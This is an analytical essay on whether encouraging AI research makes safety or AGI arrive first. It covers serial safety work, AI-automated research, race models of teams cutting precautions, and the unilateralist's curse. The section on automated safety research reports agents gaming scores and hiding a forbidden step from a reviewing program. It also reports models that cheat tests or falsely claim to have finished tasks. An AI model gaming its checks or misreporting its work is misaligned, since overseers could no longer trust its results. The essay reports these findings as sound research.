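If at least 72 of the 500 newcomers (about 14%) go into safety, safety comes first. If 17 or fewer do, the dangerous period lasts longer than the original ten years. For any number in between, encouragement shortens the period but doesn't eliminate it. So on this model the second premise, read strictly, is true only if newcomers avoid safety work considerably more than existing researchers do. Conference papers suggest that newcomers have lately avoided it less than existing researchers.

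The two-rate model therefore gives the premise little support. A defender of the premise has to add something to the model, and the two main candidates are changes outside research that happen at their own pace and safety work that extra people cannot speed up.

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether slower economic growth would give the world a better chance of developing Friendly AI (FAI) before unfriendly AI. Wei Dai gave illustrative numbers in a comment on the post. In this example, unfriendly AI requires 1,000 units of work and gets ten a year, while Friendly AI requires 2,000 and gets one. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35.

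Growth doesn't change the order here, though it brings Friendly AI forward from 2,000 years away to a little over 90. Research at those rates would still produce it too late, so a good outcome depended on some change of course, and growth removes about 65 of the years in which one could happen. Wei Dai accepted that growth might make such a change more likely in any given year, but doubted that this would make up for the lost time.

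Yudkowsky replied that most of the likely changes would come from the movement made up of people already worried about the problem, which was growing faster than the economy. Another commenter thought this was the best single argument that economic growth might be harmful, but pointed out that it depends on how much that growth speeds up the movement's. If the movement recruits proportionally faster in a richer world, the extra time from a slower economy doesn't help. He did not know how anyone could measure this. The argument is more convincing for governments, because passing a law or negotiating a treaty takes a certain amount of time however fast AI research is going.

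### Work that extra people cannot speed up

In serial work, each step has to wait for the one before it, so adding people does not shorten it much. If even a little of the work is serial, equal growth in safety and AGI research can change which finishes first.

Doubling all research can make AGI arrive before safety work is finished, even if safety's share of the research stays the same. In a hypothetical case, AGI is 20 years away at the present pace. Safety needs 15 years of work that extra people can divide among themselves, followed by three years of work that they cannot shorten, so it is finished after 18 years, before AGI arrives. If all research doubles, AGI arrives after ten years. The divisible safety work then takes seven and a half years, but the serial work still takes three, so safety is finished after ten and a half years, half a year after AGI arrives.

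If research speeds up by a factor of k, AGI takes 20/k years and safety takes 15/k + 3. Safety comes first only if k is below 5/3, so speeding up research by more than two-thirds puts AGI first. At half the original pace, AGI takes 40 years and safety takes 33, which increases safety's lead from two years to seven.

The example makes two unstated assumptions. The first is that AGI research has no serial work. If three of AGI's 20 years were also serial, doubling the research would put AGI at 11.5 years and safety at 10.5, and no amount of extra research would put AGI ahead. If AGI had one serial year, doubling would make both take 10.5 years. The premise therefore requires safety research to be more serial than capabilities research, not just partly serial. The second assumption is that safety's three serial years come before or after the rest of the work. If a few people can do the serial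 part while everyone else does the divisible part, safety takes only 7.5 years after the doubling and finishes well before AGI.

Yudkowsky gave the classic reasons for thinking that safety is the more serial of the two. He expected Friendly AI to require a theory of how a system can improve itself without losing its goals, and thought that this sort of work depends on mathematics and insight. People trying to build unfriendly AI can put together many separate pieces until something works, and brute computing power probably helps them more. He concluded that slower economic growth is good news, and that he would rather live in a world where the deadline was 2055 than one where it was 2035. A richer world would also have more money and more geniuses for safety, but he expected most of the extra to push towards the unfriendly kind. (He was not proposing that anyone set out to slow the economy,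 which he thought would have very small effects and might be risky.)

In a later version, one alignment researcher supposes that making AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of work. Nine hundred are in five-year pieces that many people can do at once, and the other hundred are in four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because 24 years is too short for the long pieces, even if the other 900 person-years of work get done. On this view, many people can share the work of observing how existing systems behave, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds has to happen in sequence. A field can spend years building on slightly wrong concepts before younger researchers replace them, and if that has to happen three times, five frantic years at the end will not be enough.

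This may well be true of some safety research, but not of most current work. Many teams can run experiments at the same time in interpretability, red-teaming and the other subjects that dominate safety papers. A defender of the claim could answer that researchers do what they can finish and publish, which may not be what the problem needs. That is a fair answer, but it means nobody can test the claim by looking at current research.

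The philosopher Toby Ord considered serial work as one of several factors in deciding when to do research on existential risk. Deep research can be like building a skyscraper, where each storey has to be finished before the next is started, so some of it should start early. But he said he was least certain about this factor. He wasn't sure how many years ahead the work has to begin, and the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most. That is much closer to the three years in the first example than to 25.

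Ord also gave a reason to wait. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help, and a person who spends a decade on safety now may turn out to have worked on the wrong problem or on one that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that a given amount of specific research is worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later. The two-rate model treats all units of work alike, so if Ord is right, it exaggerates how much early safety work contributes. He also reported an argument for early work from Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AGI comes sooner than people expect, few of them will have worked on safety by then, so early work is most valuable in that case.

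Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, told Yudkowsky that his argument depended on too many claims. For it to hold, the future must depend mainly on whether the first AGI is friendly, AGI must come fairly soon, and success must depend on a theory of stable goals in particular. Each might be true, but Christiano thought the combination so improbable that the effect on AI safety could not be the most important effect of economic progress. The objection weakens the conclusion about growth more than the narrower point about research. Someone deciding whether to subsidise AI research doesn't have to believe that the subsidy's effect on safety outweighs every other effect of a richer world.

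Capabilities research has serial stages too. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by the economist Phil Trammell (2026), argues that extra researchers help only as far as somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results, because a second team doing the same work adds almost nothing. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it, test it and then repeat the process. Training an AI model also consists partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones. Trammell does not compare safety with capabilities, but his argument means we can't assume that only safety research has serial stages.

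Safety might also fail to keep pace with the rest because suitable researchers are scarce, whatever the order of steps. Wei Dai thought that giving an AI the right values was more a philosophical problem than a technical one, and that the world has plenty of technical talent left to recruit but much less philosophical talent. In that case, money raises c but hardly raises s, even if philosophers could in principle divide the work. A funder could test this fairly directly by advertising more posts for philosophical work on safety and seeing who applies.

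### Whether more research means faster progress

The examples so far assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research. Economists usually assume a smaller effect. In a standard model of innovation, the rate of new discoveries is L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and A is the current level of technology. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers help, and β determines how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances. If λ is one half, doubling the researchers raises the rate by only 41%. In the example with three serial years, AGI then arrives after 14.1 years and safety after 13.6, so safety still comes first. It would take nearly 2.8 times as many researchers to reverse the order.

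This reduces the effect of general encouragement only if λ is the same in both fields. If extra people get in each other's way more in safety than in capabilities, doubling research effort in both fields favours capabilities, even when no steps in safety research have to be done one after another.

The other exponent concerns how long progress lasts. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a technology can keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers only if a 1% higher level of technology produces more than 1% more discoveries. The paper cites Bloom and co-authors (2020), who found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors fall well short of this, so even steady progress needs more and more research. Estimates for software and AI algorithms also fall short, as long as AI does none of the research.

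If so, much of the money and talent now entering AI research only maintains the present pace, and AGI would arrive somewhat later if the field stopped growing. The same presumably applies to safety research once people have solved its easier problems. Safety is the younger field, so it may have more easy problems left, and an extra researcher there may get more done. But this is a guess, and people who believe the remaining problems are deep would guess the opposite.

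AI progress also depends on computing power, which researchers cannot replace with more thinking. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. If the two effects multiply, algorithms account for a little over two-fifths of the combined growth and compute for the rest. A newer estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, which would raise the algorithms' share to about three-fifths.

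Even the work on algorithms uses a lot of compute. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into the final training of its models. If progress is limited by the compute available for experiments, hiring another thousand researchers will mostly make researchers wait longer for chips. Economists have tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for experimental compute in AI, but the results were inconclusive.

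The type of support a government or donor gives therefore matters. Scholarships add people, while cheap electricity and tax relief on data centres add compute. If capabilities research is short of chips and safety research is short of people, scholarships may speed up safety more than AGI, even when only a few of the students choose safety. Subsidies for data centres would then speed up AGI more than safety. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that computing power helps unfriendly AI more. The pattern may not last, though, because some safety experiments also require large models, which safety researchers in universities can't easily access.

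Conference papers are a poor guide to c for the same reason. Much of the work that matters stays unpublished inside the companies, and university teams mostly lack the compute to test an idea on a large model. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been slower at small scale than at the frontier, about 1.5-fold a year against 2.5-fold. An improvement may thus matter a great deal in the largest models and hardly show up in the ones a university can afford. Nobody outside the companies can say how many of the thousands of papers accepted each year have affected a frontier model. It is probably a small fraction, so a policy that doubled the number of papers could bring AGI forward by much less than the two-rate model predicts. (Universities also train the people whom the companies hire, and that effect may be larger than the effect of the papers.)

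The same discount applies to safety papers. A method for detecting deception doesn't make a model safer until its developer uses it, and a laboratory may ignore outside safety research just as it ignores outside capabilities research.

### When AI systems do the research

If AI agents do research, a laboratory can add researchers by running more copies of a model. The amount of research then depends on how many chips the laboratory gives its agents and how good the agents are. More capable models produce more research, which produces more capable models, so c rises by itself.

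In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's research institute describes this as already under way. Anthropic delegates a growing part of AI development to AI systems, which speeds the work up, although it says that they cannot yet design their own successors and that reaching that point is "not inevitable". Cunningham and colleagues collect the figures available for 2026:

- Technical workers who answered a survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
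- Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models, gives a productivity gain of roughly four times.
- A report by Favaro and Clark found that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

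None of these measures how much faster AI capabilities are improving. The productivity gains are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues call their size hard to interpret, though the trend is clearly upward. An engineer who merges eight times as much code has not necessarily made eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI gave no starting point for the hundredfold rise, and a share that grows 100-fold from almost nothing can still be modest. Models also perform unevenly on tests of AI research. They generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems.

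Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no further growth in human researchers or compute. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above one. The first is the return to research, which they set to one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort (people and compute together) have both about tripled each year. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability, which they put at about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The third is the increase in research productivity from one more point on the index. For the product to be above one, this increase must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. From the gains that engineers report, they estimate that it has been around 9% since coding agents appeared.

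The product is a little under 0.6. If algorithms triple in efficiency in a year, the index rises by about seven points. At 9% a point, the improved AI raises research effort by a factor of about 1.9, but another tripling of efficiency would need research effort to triple. New people and chips still have to supply the difference. On these figures, the amount of ordinary research still affects when AGI arrives, but less than it did when AI contributed nothing.

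Two of the researchers behind the paper call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They say the evidence for bottlenecks in data, compute or experiments is not overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% has been rising, so a loop that was too weak in September could become strong enough without any new kind of breakthrough.

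An earlier analysis, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reaches a more alarming conclusion about a later stage, in which AI has taken over every part of AI research and the stock of chips is fixed. It estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months and that efficiency is probably growing faster than the research effort behind it. Once AI does the research, each round of improvement would therefore add more than enough research capacity to produce the next. Fixed compute would limit the number of experiments, and training each new model could take months, but better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for both in the past and might continue to do so.

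Cunningham and colleagues disagree with Forethought less than it seems, because they estimate how much AI helps with research now, while people still do a good deal of it, and Forethought's scenario begins when people do none. Still, Trammell argues that historical growth rates alone can't establish Forethought's result. A laboratory also needs to keep finding better ways to divide work among its agents. If these methods improve as fast as the number of agents grows, the explosion goes ahead, but if they improve more slowly, it may be slower or may not happen. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases, so a million of them may contribute far fewer than a million different ideas. In a later essay on self-improving AI, Ord stresses the time each round of improvement takes. Growth can reach infinity only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

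AI agents bear on the second premise because they may speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Suppose they make capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast. If AGI was 20 years away and safety 18, AGI is now two years away and safety six. AGI now comes first, although nobody encouraged capabilities at the expense of safety and the share of people working on each may not have changed. The share that matters is then the share of agents and chips working on safety, adjusted for how good the agents are at each kind of work.

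Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect such a difference. AI might advance quickly on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as optimising algorithms, writing code and doing parts of mathematics, and lag where checking is hard. Whether AI advances quickly or lags in safety research would then depend on how easily a computer can check the results.

### Automated safety research

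Some safety research is relatively easy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to correct in small language models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and helping with harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate program. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's code.

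The score measured how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests so that failing to improve on any one of them made the combined score zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved on the untrained model's result on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

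Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher, overtaking the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150. But the agents could test and revise their methods, while each researcher submitted a single idea and never saw a result. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero after the check on other abilities. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The results are stronger evidence that agents can try many ideas at low cost than that their ideas are better.

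In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. That version then scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone hoping that safety can keep up, because a weaker model did much of a job on a stronger one that normally takes a large team. But the audit covered only the ten faults that the agent was trying to correct, and two of the three authors work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme.

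The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, though some tried to hide a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues note that the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

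Chen and colleagues also warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability even when agents do the work. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour and a test gives a clear score. Harder faults may appear only when a model works by itself for days, which makes each trial much longer, and nobody has written tests for faults that haven't been seen yet. Capabilities researchers get quick feedback more often.

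Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if none of them intends to deceive anyone. This worries them more than slowness does. A capabilities researcher can train a model and measure whether it does better, but a safety researcher can't release a powerful model into a dangerous situation to see whether it behaves, and has to judge from indirect evidence. They believe people are systematically bad at some of these judgements, such as deciding how much ten reassuring experiments prove when all ten depend on the same assumption.

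Human researchers make the same mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an agent's to be harder to find. Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, and agents built from the same model will tend to share them. Bowkis and colleagues point to signs of trouble in current systems. When a coding task is impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. People can catch most such errors now, but they may not be able to when the agent's output is a long argument about whether its successor is safe.

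In the two-rate model, this means s can look much higher than it is. A laboratory might go ahead believing it had finished the S units of safety work when a good part of that work was wrong. Better methods of checking would help, but the work of developing them is also hard to check.

Automation might also shorten some of the serial work. Suppose that agents speed up all the divisible work in the earlier example tenfold, so that AGI arrives after two years and the divisible safety work takes 18 months. Safety then comes first only if the three years of serial work shrink to less than six months. If an AI system thinks faster than a person, it gets through a chain of ideas sooner, so an insight that takes a mathematician ten years need not take a machine that long. But agents can do little to shorten a trial that requires observing a model's behaviour over several months, or the time people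 need to understand a safety argument before they rely on it.

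## Why more competing teams can mean less care

The third premise is that teams take less care as more of them compete to build AGI. No such race has finished, so the evidence comes partly from how companies behave under competition today and partly from mathematical models of what sensible, self-interested teams would do. This section starts with the models because they show what the premise depends on.

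### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

In the simplest such model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because the race is over.

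For example, a team with a capability of 3.0 that takes every precaution scores 2.0. A rival with a capability of 2.6 would lose if it were equally careful. If it cuts its safety to 0.5, it scores 2.1 and wins, but with a 50% chance of disaster.

Whether the rival would want to do this depends on its enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, it doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the example, the rival can expect 0.5 from skimping and 1 − e from letting the careful team win, so it skimps if e is above 0.5.

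The stronger team can anticipate this and cut its own precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. They suggest that teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with skimping on precautions. A team that drops every precaution adds one point to its score. That point can make up for the largest possible difference in capability if µ is 1, but only a tenth of it if µ is 10.

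What each team does also depends on what it knows, and Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three conditions.

In the **no-information** case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and making that win riskier lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), and teams choose total safety if that number is above 1. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own win riskier.

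**Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take less care than stronger ones.

When information is public, every team knows every team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between teams. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which overtaking isn't worthwhile. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 means 30% safety and a 70% chance of disaster.

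The table gives the overall chance of disaster at full enmity (e = 1), worked out from the paper's formulas.

| µ | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams raises the risk in most of these cases. It always raises the risk when information is public. When there is no information, adding teams raises the risk unless capability matters so much that every team chooses total safety anyway.

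Adding teams can lower the risk, however, when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. With two teams, a team skimps on safety if its capability is below 2, and the winner falls below 2 only when both teams do, which happens 4% of the time. With five, a team skimps if its capability is below 5, but all five fall below 5 only 3% of the time, and the winner is then usually not far below 5. At full enmity, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 7.3. Armstrong and colleagues don't think this supports splitting teams up, except in very specific situations, because the new teams would have to stay ignorant of each other's capabilities. They recommend encouraging groups to merge.

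Lower enmity reduces the risk in every condition. With five teams and µ = 4, halving enmity (e) lowers the risks from 20%, 33% and 45% to 0%, 4% and 27%. In the no-information formula, enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so halving enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams.

The same formula suggests that the first rival adds far more risk than later ones. A team with no competitors would choose total safety, since it gains nothing by skimping. At µ = 1 and full enmity, a second team raises the risk from zero to 50%, but going from five teams to six raises it only from 80% to 83%. If the race already has several serious competitors, encouraging AI research in general may not add much risk by bringing in new teams. Much of the encouragement would also go to existing teams, which wouldn't increase n in the model.

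A lone team is completely safe in the model because disasters happen only when teams deliberately skimp on safety. The model leaves out the risk that a team tries to be careful but makes a mistake.

### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Teams are safest when none of them knows how capable it or its rivals are. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state, because people knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. At full enmity, private information is at least as safe as public information. With lower enmity and a low µ, public information can be safer. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, two teams run a 56% risk of disaster with private information and 42% with public.

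Part of the result comes from assuming that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states racing to build a dangerous technology, where the state that is ahead is more likely to win but not certain to. For a given lead, its chance of winning rises with the race's decisiveness, m. A lead of 0.1 gives it a 52% chance if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

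Risk generally rises with how decisive a small lead is, because there is little to gain by dropping a precaution for a lead that settles little. Public information is the more dangerous kind only in decisive races. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this starts at a decisiveness of m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. Below that, public information reduces risk, because states that discover they are far apart compete less hard, and this outweighs the corner-cutting by states that discover they are close.

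So we can't safely conclude from the 2013 model that laboratories should hide their progress from one another, because nobody knows whether a small lead in AGI would be decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. If the loser tests its system too, its carelessness can hurt everyone, but most of the benefit of its care goes to others. With no information, enmity of 0.9 and equal weight on both states' precautions, each state chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted (except where it would choose total safety anyway). This version of the model seems closer to AI, because several companies build and release powerful systems and each release carries its own risk.

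The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give fit their model fairly well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and American spending on the bomb grew enormously. But they chose these cases to illustrate the model, and most of them show states hurrying or keeping secrets more clearly than they show states giving up safety. The clearest example of giving up safety is the first atomic test, which went ahead although some of the physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. By then, calculations had made that look improbable.

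### The safety tax

The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a system safely. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat it as a budget tradeoff in which developers split their spending between safety and performance. In *Racing to the Precipice*, total safety lowers a team's score by one point.

In that model, a lower tax always helps. Cutting it to a quarter has the same effect as multiplying µ by four, and lowers the risk for five teams with public information from 83% to 45%. This is an argument for safety research that lowers the tax on precautions, which would help even if nobody could reduce the number of teams.

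In later models, competition can waste some of the benefit of safety research. Suppose a company is willing to run a 10% risk of disaster, and a new method halves the risk of its current system to 5%. The company can keep the safer system, or it can build a more powerful one that carries the old 10% risk and gives it a better chance against its rivals. Economists call the second choice risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because of a seat belt.

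Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of this choice by Robert Trager and four co-authors. Each company faces a trade-off between safety and performance, and a safety breakthrough lets it have more of either. Competition can push companies to use the whole breakthrough to increase performance, which leaves the world no safer. If a company is already building the most powerful system it can, it has no more performance to gain, so a breakthrough makes it safer. Small breakthroughs may therefore do most good among the companies that care least about safety, while careful companies might respond to one by taking more risk.

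According to Modeling Cooperation, safety improvements can even raise the total risk in this model, but only under restrictive assumptions that are very unlikely to hold in practice. Usually, companies respond to a safety improvement by going faster, which cancels part of the benefit. This is a reason to lower estimates of what safety research is worth, but not to think it worthless.

### Rivals that fall behind

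*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also shows risk compensation, in a model that runs over several periods. Two states learn about a technology in stages. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the last stage of knowledge can use the technology without risk, so each state has a reason to wait. A disaster is worse for both states than losing.

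In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and using a weaker, better-understood version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If using the most powerful version carries a 16% risk, both states use it at once. If it carries an 18% risk, the state that is behind holds off and the leader uses the weaker version. Above about 20%, both states wait, and if they draw level they use only the weaker version. Working through the rules gives an overall chance of disaster of about 17% in the first case, 9% in the second and 4% in the third. Reducing the risk of the most powerful version from just over 20% to 16% therefore makes a disaster about four times as likely.

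A much larger improvement would still have helped, because if the most powerful version carried almost no risk, it wouldn't matter that both states rushed to use it. Stafford and colleagues also look only at the safest equilibrium in each case, and real rivals might settle on a less safe one.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, with public information, a bigger lead always makes the winner safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the effect of a lead depends on how desperate and how capable the trailing state is. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state's technology is unlikely to work, that state waits, and the danger arises if it catches up. If enmity is high and its cruder technology might well work, it gambles, because it has little other hope of winning. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before its rival causes a disaster. In this second case, the world is safer once the two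 are level.

This complicates the advice that a careful developer should build a long lead so that it has time for precautions. A long lead gives it that time only if its rivals are too weak to gamble or don't much mind losing.

### Regulating a race

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models when a regulator should step in. Teams choose whether to take precautions, and over time they copy whichever choice has worked better. A team that ignores precautions moves faster but risks a setback. When the prize is close and the risk is high, teams learn to take precautions without a regulator. When the prize is close and the risk is low, they learn to ignore precautions, but society gains more from the speed than it loses in setbacks, so enforcing precautions does harm. Regulation helps only between these two levels of risk, where the choice that is best for each team leaves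 everybody worse off. When the prize is far off, a regulator should even encourage risk-taking under some conditions.

This is a good argument against regulating every use of AI as though it were equally dangerous. It is weaker against regulating AGI if an AGI accident could be an existential catastrophe, because the benefits of speed would have to be enormous to make up for even a small chance of that. A related model by Naudé and Dimitri (2020), which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, is more favourable to intervention. In this model, taxes on development and well-designed government purchasing can encourage teams racing within one country to cooperate, which reduces the risk.

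### How far to trust the models

Nobody has fitted any of these models to data or knows how to measure µ or e for a real company, so the 83% in the table is not a real-world estimate. These models can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, or that a general claim has exceptions.

The best-supported claim is that more enmity between teams never lowers risk in these models. This holds in all three, by Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues, although they make different assumptions about luck, time and information. The popular claim that more teams mean more risk has weaker support. Emery-Xu and colleagues model only two racers. Stafford and colleagues extend their model to three or more, but mainly to compare cases by who is ahead. They find that two leaders and one straggler can sometimes be safer than either one leader or a three-way tie. The third premise therefore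 rests mostly on *Racing to the Precipice*, where it has an exception.

All the models also assume a trade-off between safety and winning. Competition could increase care where a precaution improves the product or a customer insists on it. Some people doubt that developers weigh precautions this way at all. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* finds such models very useful in some situations, such as when a reasonable developer is in a hurry, and poor in others. The loss of usefulness is an important predictor of whether a precaution is politically feasible, but other factors may together matter more. A chief executive might reject a precaution that barely reduces usefulness because it would embarrass someone, or, after a scandal, accept one that reduces it a lot.

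### One mistaken team is enough

More teams can also be dangerous even if none of them skimps on safety or cares who wins. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. Each member judges the step's value and may get it wrong. If the step is harmful, it takes only the most optimistic member thinking it worthwhile for it to happen. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

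Their historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Suppose several projects have each built a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its system safe and releasing it. The chance of at least one mistaken release is 10% with one project, 41% with five and 88% with 20. In general, if each of N members of a group has an independent chance p of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

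Those figures hold only if the projects make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely because they read the same papers, hire from the same universities and run many of the same tests. If they always reached the same verdict, the chance that at least one goes wrong would stay at 10% however many there were. For an intermediate case, suppose that a flaw in a shared test misleads everyone 5% of the time, and that each project's own mistakes bring its total chance of error to 10%. The chance that at least one goes wrong is then 28% with five projects and 68% with 20. Correlation weakens the curse, but it also makes the projects less useful as checks on each other, since the others are more likely to miss a flaw that one has missed.

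The 10% also doesn't have to be the same for every team. New teams may be less experienced than established ones, and a single reckless team can add more to the total risk than several careful ones. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that even if everyone leans towards pessimism, the chance of a mistaken approval keeps growing with the number of people who can act, as long as large enough errors are possible.

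A team that understands this can adjust for it by asking, before it acts, how good the step would look if every other team had decided against it. In a model used by Bostrom and colleagues, where the typical error is one unit of value, each member of a group of two should act only if the estimated value is above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if it is above 1. A simpler rule is to hold a majority vote and accept the result. If five projects each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.9%, compared with a 41% chance of a mistake when any one of them can go ahead alone.

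One objection is that people who defied the consensus have often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. They concede that, historically, a rule against acting alone might not have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, builds on that concession to argue that independent action has mostly been beneficial.

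Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successes better than failures, and that scholars in earlier centuries deferred too much to authority, so a push towards independence was useful then. The reply is a strong argument for tolerating dissent in general, but it is weaker for AGI because people survived past failed experiments and learned from them. One release that causes an existential catastrophe would outweigh a very long run of good ones.

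### The case for many developers

The 0.9% figure can also be used to argue for having many teams. Five independent groups are better judges of a system's safety than one, as long as no single group can release it against the others' judgement. If there is only one project, nobody outside it knows enough to say that its tests are inadequate, and its staff may come to share its blind spots. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults in each other's work. They may also try different safety methods, so if one team's method fails, the other teams don't have to start again.

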